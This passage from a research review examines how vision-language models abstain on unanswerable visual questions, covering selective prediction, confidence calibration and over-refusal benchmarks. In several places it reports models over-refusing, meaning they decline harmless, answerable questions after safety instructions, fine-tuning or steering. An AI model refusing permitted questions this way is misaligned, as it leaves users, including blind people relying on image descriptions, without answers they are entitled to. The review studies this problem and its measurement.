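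These rates probably understate how often models refuse unanswerable questions in general. Zhu and colleagues tested each candidate question on five strong models and kept it only if at least three attempted an answer. If each of the five refused half of all such questions, independently of the others, each would refuse only 31% of the questions that were kept. This selection is similar to the way human-adversarial questions are chosen, and it affects those five models most.

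Answering a question that the image cannot settle is not always a mistake. Someone who asks why elephants are by the water may be glad to hear that they probably came to drink, as long as the model makes clear that this is a guess. A third of the benchmark's questions are subjective, and people often answer those with an opinion.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model noticed the missing evidence either. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, sorted refusals by stated reason: insufficient evidence, safety, or no clear reason. They asked three open models 900 MoHoBench questions and changed only the instruction. The table shows refusals, then refusals citing insufficient evidence, each as a percentage of all responses.

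| Instruction before the question | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 8.6 | 26.6 / 18.7 | 34.7 / 24.4 |
| Refuse if the image lacks evidence | 40.9 / 31.7 | 65.4 / 55.2 | 65.0 / 55.8 |
| Refuse if the request is harmful | 27.1 / 16.0 | 32.9 / 19.3 | 33.1 / 23.2 |
| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3 / 37.3 | 57.4 / 40.8 | 56.2 / 43.9 |

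The safety instruction nearly doubled InternVL3-2B's refusals, even though the questions were harmless. Only 1.3% of its responses cited safety, and most of the added refusals cited insufficient evidence or gave no clear reason. Merely mentioning refusal seems to make this model refuse more, so its stated reason is weak evidence of why it refused.

The position of the instruction also affected refusals. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points for the InternVL3 models and raised it by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL. Across the three instructions and three models, moving the instruction switched 14% to 24% of responses between answering and refusing.

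Suresh and colleagues next trained the models on 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, raised refusal rates to between 88% and 95% without any instruction. Preference training with DPO raised them to 89% for Qwen2.5-VL but only 31% for InternVL3-8B. Many of the responses were muddled, and up to 31% of InternVL3-2B's responses after supervised fine-tuning contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

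They also steered the models, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had done with the blue bananas. They shifted each model's hidden states along the average difference between its hidden states for questions it had refused and for questions it had answered. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model and instruction. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no such effect. Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited insufficient evidence.

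Neither the trained nor the steered models refused to describe a photograph, and their accuracy on MMMU hardly changed. But a request to describe a photograph is very different from a MoHoBench question, so the models may have learned to refuse a certain style of question, whether or not the image can answer it. Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one in the same style, as in MM-UPD, would be a better test.

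### Steering with "Dr. No"

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering a model towards abstention worsens its performance on answerable questions. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at once.

To find the relevant features, they gave LLaVA-1.6-7B multiple-choice questions from GQA with "Unanswerable" as an extra option. They made some of the questions unanswerable by swapping images, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct option. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model reads a new question, the method changes its hidden state to

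new state = old state + g × α × (abstention directions − answering directions)

Here α sets the steering strength. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the question already activates the abstention features, which is meant to protect answerable questions.

The table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns are dual accuracy on MM-UPD.

| Method | UNK-VQA, answerable | UNK-VQA, unanswerable | Absent answer | Wrong answer set | Wrong image |
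|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Both | 4.0 | 95.8 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised accuracy by 17.1 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 6.0 on answerable ones. If both kinds count equally, it raises overall accuracy only when more than 26% of questions are unanswerable. VizWiz is just above that threshold. The tradeoff is more favorable if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal, since some of the new refusals replace wrong answers.

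In Hasanov and colleagues' results, the instruction alone does better than Dr. No alone on two of the three MM-UPD tests, although they say that Dr. No beats both the instruction and the unsteered model on all three. The sparse features may matter little, because applying the same kind of steering directly to the hidden states gave nearly the same balance on UNK-VQA, with 33.1% on answerable questions and 45.2% on unanswerable ones.

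Even with Dr. No, dual accuracy was lowest when the correct option was missing, perhaps because the question and image still fit together. Abstention may not be a single skill, since LLaVA-NeXT-34B abstained on 64% of questions with the wrong image when Miyai and colleagues trained it on questions missing the correct option, and on 96% when they trained it on wrong images. *CLIP-UP* (2025) describes a way to detect unanswerable questions by giving a VLM information from CLIP about how well the image and text match.

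### Whether the prompt causes the failure

The low scores could reflect prompts that don't allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Models may respond to these prompts like a student who must choose A, B, C or D and so chooses one even if all four are wrong.

Miyai and colleagues tested this by adding either a "None of the above" option or an instruction to choose it when every option is wrong, and they made the same change to the solvable questions. The table shows dual accuracy (%) on the absent-answer test. The last column gives accuracy on the solvable questions with a prompt designed to maximise it.

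| Model | Plain prompt | Option added | Instruction added | Solvable questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 74.4 |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4V | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 80.0 |

The objection is largely right about LLaVA-1.5, which scored near zero because it had no option to abstain. But even with the better of the two changes, every model stayed more than 20 points below its accuracy on solvable questions. The instruction made CogVLM choose "None of the above" for most solvable questions. The extra option lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score, and Miyai and colleagues suspect this was because the model had never seen "None of the above" as a correct answer in training.

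The MM-AQA results are the best evidence that models can recognise more unanswerable questions than they do by default. With the strong instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 41.7% of the unanswerable MMMU questions, while its overall abstention rate implies that it abstained on only about 5% of the answerable ones. If the instruction had only made the model more reluctant to answer, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. The model still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions, so the ordinary prompt explains only part of the failure.

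MoHoBench has no answer options, so a model can always decline to answer. Most models still tried to answer most of the questions, although the way Zhu and colleagues selected the questions exaggerates this.

Scores under an ordinary prompt measure a model's default behavior, which matters to a blind person who photographs a soup can and just asks what it is. An app developer can add an instruction to abstain, but should also check how many answerable questions the model then refuses. On UNK-VQA, such an instruction cut LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

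## Answering only when confident, and refusing too much

A VLM may often misread a street sign in a photograph even though a person can read it. The photograph then contains the answer to "What street is this?", unlike a question about a soup can whose label is out of the frame. A blind person who can't check the photograph may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. The system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

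coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right when it answers all of them. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 15%. With a higher confidence threshold, it answers only 60 questions and gets 57 right, so its coverage is 60% and its risk is 5%. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage.

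A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. But a calibrated model can still be useless for selective prediction. If a model is right 85% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 85%, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

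Selective prediction depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% when confidence scores are random.

### A selector for visual questions

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought selective prediction to VQA. Of the four models they tested on VQA v2, CLIP-ViL was the most accurate, with a VQA accuracy of 70.0%. The table shows CLIP-ViL's highest coverage, in per cent, at four levels of risk.

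| Source of confidence | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's answer | 6.8 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 |
| The same probability after calibration | 12.4 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 82.5 |
| Learned selector | 15.7 | 37.9 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Perfect selector | 65.7 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 87.5 |

The learned selector is a small network that predicts an answer's VQA accuracy from the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. Whitehead and colleagues trained it on 86,000 questions that the VQA model had not trained on. The selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk but made almost no difference at 20%.

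Even with the selector, CLIP-ViL answers only 15.7% of questions at 1% risk. Answering every question would earn it 70% of the available credit, so at 1% risk it gives up more than three quarters of the credit it could have earned.

Whitehead and colleagues also trained a selector that received only the question. At 1% risk it let the model answer almost no questions, but at 20% risk its coverage was 76.3%, compared with 82.3% for the full selector on the same validation data. The question alone therefore predicts fairly well whether the model will be right, presumably because some types of question are much easier than others. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) warns of this shortcut in medical VQA, where a confidence score can depend on the type of question and not on the image.

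### Charging for wrong answers

Coverage and risk make it hard to compare a model that answers more questions with one that makes fewer mistakes. Whitehead and colleagues combine them in a score called effective reliability, which subtracts a cost c for each wrong answer. Each question scores

- its VQA accuracy, if the model's answer earns any credit
- −c, if the model's answer earns no credit
- 0, if the model abstains

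and effective reliability is the average over all questions. With c = 10, the two strategies from the earlier example score

answering all 100 questions: (85 − 15 × 10) / 100 = −0.65

answering 60 questions: (57 − 3 × 10) / 100 = 0.27

With c = 1, the order reverses. Answering everything scores 0.70, and answering 60 questions scores 0.54. If an answer has probability p of being right and is otherwise wrong, giving it is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) × c is above zero, or

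p > c / (1 + c)

The model should be more than 50% sure when c is 1, 91% when c is 10, and 99% when c is 100.

The table gives CLIP-ViL's effective reliability, in per cent.

| Strategy | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| Use the probability of the answer | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Use the learned selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Abstain on every wrong answer and no others | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

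The score is lenient towards unusual answers. For the question about how somebody is cutting vegetables, "with knife" gets 30% credit because one annotator wrote it, so it adds 0.3 to the total instead of incurring a penalty. An answer that no annotator wrote subtracts the full penalty, c.

Effective reliability also reflects how well the threshold was chosen. Whitehead and colleagues set the threshold on validation questions and then applied it to the test questions, as a developer would have to. The coverage figures in the first table instead use whichever threshold works best on the test questions.

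### Confident mistakes on adversarial questions

In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) tested OFA-Large, a model with 470 million parameters, on VQA v2 questions mixed with AdVQA questions, which people wrote to make a model fail. All results are percentages.

| | VQA v2 only | 90% VQA v2, 10% AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
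| Accuracy when answering everything | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Coverage at 1% risk, probability of the answer | 16.3 | 1.3 |
| Coverage at 1% risk, learned selector | 32.9 | 25.4 |
| Effective reliability (c = 100), probability of the answer | 6.3 | −2.5 |
| Effective reliability (c = 100), learned selector | 18.8 | 10.3 |

Accuracy fell by only 3 points, but coverage based on the model's own probabilities fell almost to zero. If the model had abstained on every AdVQA question and treated the others as before, its coverage would have been nine tenths of 16.3%, or 14.7%. The rest of the drop must come from AdVQA questions that the model answered wrongly with high confidence.

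The selector in the table uses a method called Learning from Your Peers. Dancette and colleagues split the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one part. Each model then answered the part it had not seen, and the selector learned from those results. They did this because a selector can fail if it trains on the same questions as the VQA model. This happened with CLIP-ViL, possibly because the model got too many of those questions right. With OFA-Large, a selector trained on the same questions still worked well, reaching 22.7% coverage at 1% risk on the mixed questions. A selector trained on separate held-out data reached 23.5%, so Learning from Your Peers added only about 2 points.

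More adversarial questions made the problem worse. When two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, coverage at 5% risk was below 2% with the model's probabilities and around 10% with the selector. Training the selector on questions from two other shifted datasets, OK-VQA and VizWiz, did not help.

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested much stronger models on AdVQA and VizWiz. The answering model zooms in on parts of the image, and a small selector judges whether those are the right parts, whether what they show supports the answer, and whether the answer is correct. The selector was trained only on another model's answers, so it needs no access to the internals of o3 or Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares it with a selector that predicts only correctness and with the confidence stated by a model not trained for this task. Figures are in per cent.

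| | AdVQA, o3 | AdVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | VizWiz, o3 | VizWiz, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 72.4 | 81.4 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| Risk allowed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Coverage, untrained stated confidence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coverage, correctness-only selector | 3.8 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coverage, SIEVES | 8.2 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 |

For Gemini 3 Pro on AdVQA, judging the visual evidence added less than a point over predicting correctness alone. The gains on VizWiz look larger, but when the models answered without zooming in, the correctness-only selector reached only 6.3% coverage for o3 and 3.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. At coverage this low, a few confident mistakes can change the results.

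Rodriguez and Rohrbach also average coverage over seven risk levels between 1% and 30%, which can make a useless confidence score look informative. For Gemini 3 Pro on AdVQA, the untrained stated confidence gives an average coverage of 42.9%. A score would get the same average if it allowed no answers at the four strictest levels and all answers at the other three, where the model is accurate enough without abstaining.

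### Probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

There are three main ways to estimate a VLM's confidence without a separate selector: the probability of the words in its answer, the confidence it gives when prompted, and how often it repeats the same answer across attempts. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two on multiple-choice questions. These are some of the AUROC results, in per cent.

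| Model | MMBench, probability | MMBench, stated | MMStar, probability | MMStar, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 54.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.9 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 45.9 | 68.3 | 43.9 |

Probabilities were clearly better on these two benchmarks. Formatting may explain part of the difference, since Dang and colleagues entered a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a model failed to state one properly. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better for four open models, with an AUROC of 58% to 78%, compared with 32% to 57% for probabilities.

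Probabilities also become less useful when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this in open models from three families. In one of their examples, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model's reasoning moves towards 3. By the time it writes the answer, "3" is almost certain to be the next word. The probability then mostly reflects whether the answer fits the reasoning, so it is a poor guide to whether the model has read the image correctly.

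Agreement across ten attempts, where seven matching answers give a confidence of 0.7, remained reliable and often improved with reasoning. However, it requires ten answers instead of one, and it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as counting four legs on a five-legged dog. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that compare the meanings of several answers take 6 to 11 times as much computation as a single answer, yet token probabilities gave the best AUROC. The best coverage came from asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability of "yes".

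Training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separate confidences for what it saw and for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one (0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45). Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, report that this training lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-VL-8B from 40.2 to 8.1 points and raised its AUROC from 56.1% to 76.8%, averaged over ten benchmarks.

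They then tested whether the model's confidence depended on its reasoning. When they hid the reasoning from the model just before it stated its confidence, the confidence rose by about 2 points on average. In another test, they gave it correct reasoning or answers, along with versions containing a single error, such as a wrong colour or an arithmetic mistake. Its confidence was only 6.5 points higher for the correct versions. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could be well calibrated by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty. An AUROC of 76.8% is still useful for deciding when to abstain, but confidence learned this way may fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

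A confidence threshold can also lower accuracy when a model's stated confidence is misleading. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether models could tell real images from synthetic ones. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% at level 7, so keeping only its most confident answers would have made it less accurate. The confidence scores were still useful: when the researchers combined each answer and its confidence into one score for how synthetic an image looked, three of the four models ranked the images better than people did. The models were apparently biased toward calling synthetic images real.

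### Confidence when the image gets worse

A model that bases its confidence on the image should become less confident when the evidence it needs is removed from the image. Ortiz (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. When the model saw 18 frames from each video, its confidence was very well calibrated, and having it answer only above a confidence threshold lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with 63.7% of questions still answered. When it saw only 6 frames, its median confidence stayed at 0.9.

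That alone does not prove overconfidence, because six frames may be enough to answer many of the questions. Some damage to photographs also has little effect on accuracy. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL was at least 87% accurate under five of six kinds of degradation, including blur and glare. Under the sixth, severe darkness, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance.

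*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) gives stronger evidence by measuring accuracy and confidence together. As the researchers added noise to the relevant parts of the image, accuracy fell sharply while confidence hardly changed. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) found that every model also became more overconfident on medical images as image quality fell. A confidence threshold set on clear images would therefore let through more errors on poor ones.

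### Harmless questions that look risky

A model may also decline a question it could answer well because the question looks dangerous. Over-refusal means declining a question that is harmless and answerable. *MOSSBench* (2024) tests for it with harmless requests about images that may appear risky. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes its 300 image-text pairs, which fall into three categories. The examples here are invented:

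- exaggerated risk, such as asking how to clean a toy gun
- negated harm, such as asking about a poster that warns against drugs
- counterintuitive interpretation, such as asking how to shoot a dog when the picture shows a camera on a tripod

A test of harmless requests alone rewards a model that never refuses. MSSBench, which the same paper describes, has 1,820 pairs, half of them safe to answer and half unsafe, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores 50%. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) makes the safe and unsafe cases look more alike. The request is always "Describe the image", but the image contains a written instruction that may be harmful, such as how to make a bomb, or harmless, such as how to make a cake.

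These designs still don't measure whether the answers to harmless questions are correct. In a hypothetical example, four models each receive 100 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones. Of the harmless questions they answer, the first three models get 90% right and the fourth gets 30% right.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions answered correctly | Harmful questions refused | Overall refusal rate |
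|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mostly harmful questions | 10 | 81 | 90 | 50% |
| Refuses at random | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50% |
| Never refuses | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Never refuses and often answers wrongly | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish the first model from the second, or the third from the fourth. The refusal rate on harmless questions distinguishes the first two but not the last two, which differ only in accuracy. The same problem arises when a model refuses for lack of evidence, so dual accuracy also requires a correct answer to the solvable version of each question.

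The safety instruction that Suresh and colleagues added to harmless questions could plausibly cause over-refusal too. InternVL3-8B's refusals rose by 6.3 percentage points when the instruction came before the question, but by only 0.2 points when it came after. These refusals were not over-refusals, however, because the questions were unanswerable.

Counting refusals is another source of error. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal on harmless questions by checking answers against a fixed list of phrases, such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". The list also includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can occur in helpful answers, so the paper treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds. The true rates could still be higher, because a model can also refuse in words that are not on the list. For visual questions, even "I cannot" is a poor sign of refusal, since "I cannot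 see a dog in this picture" may be the correct answer.
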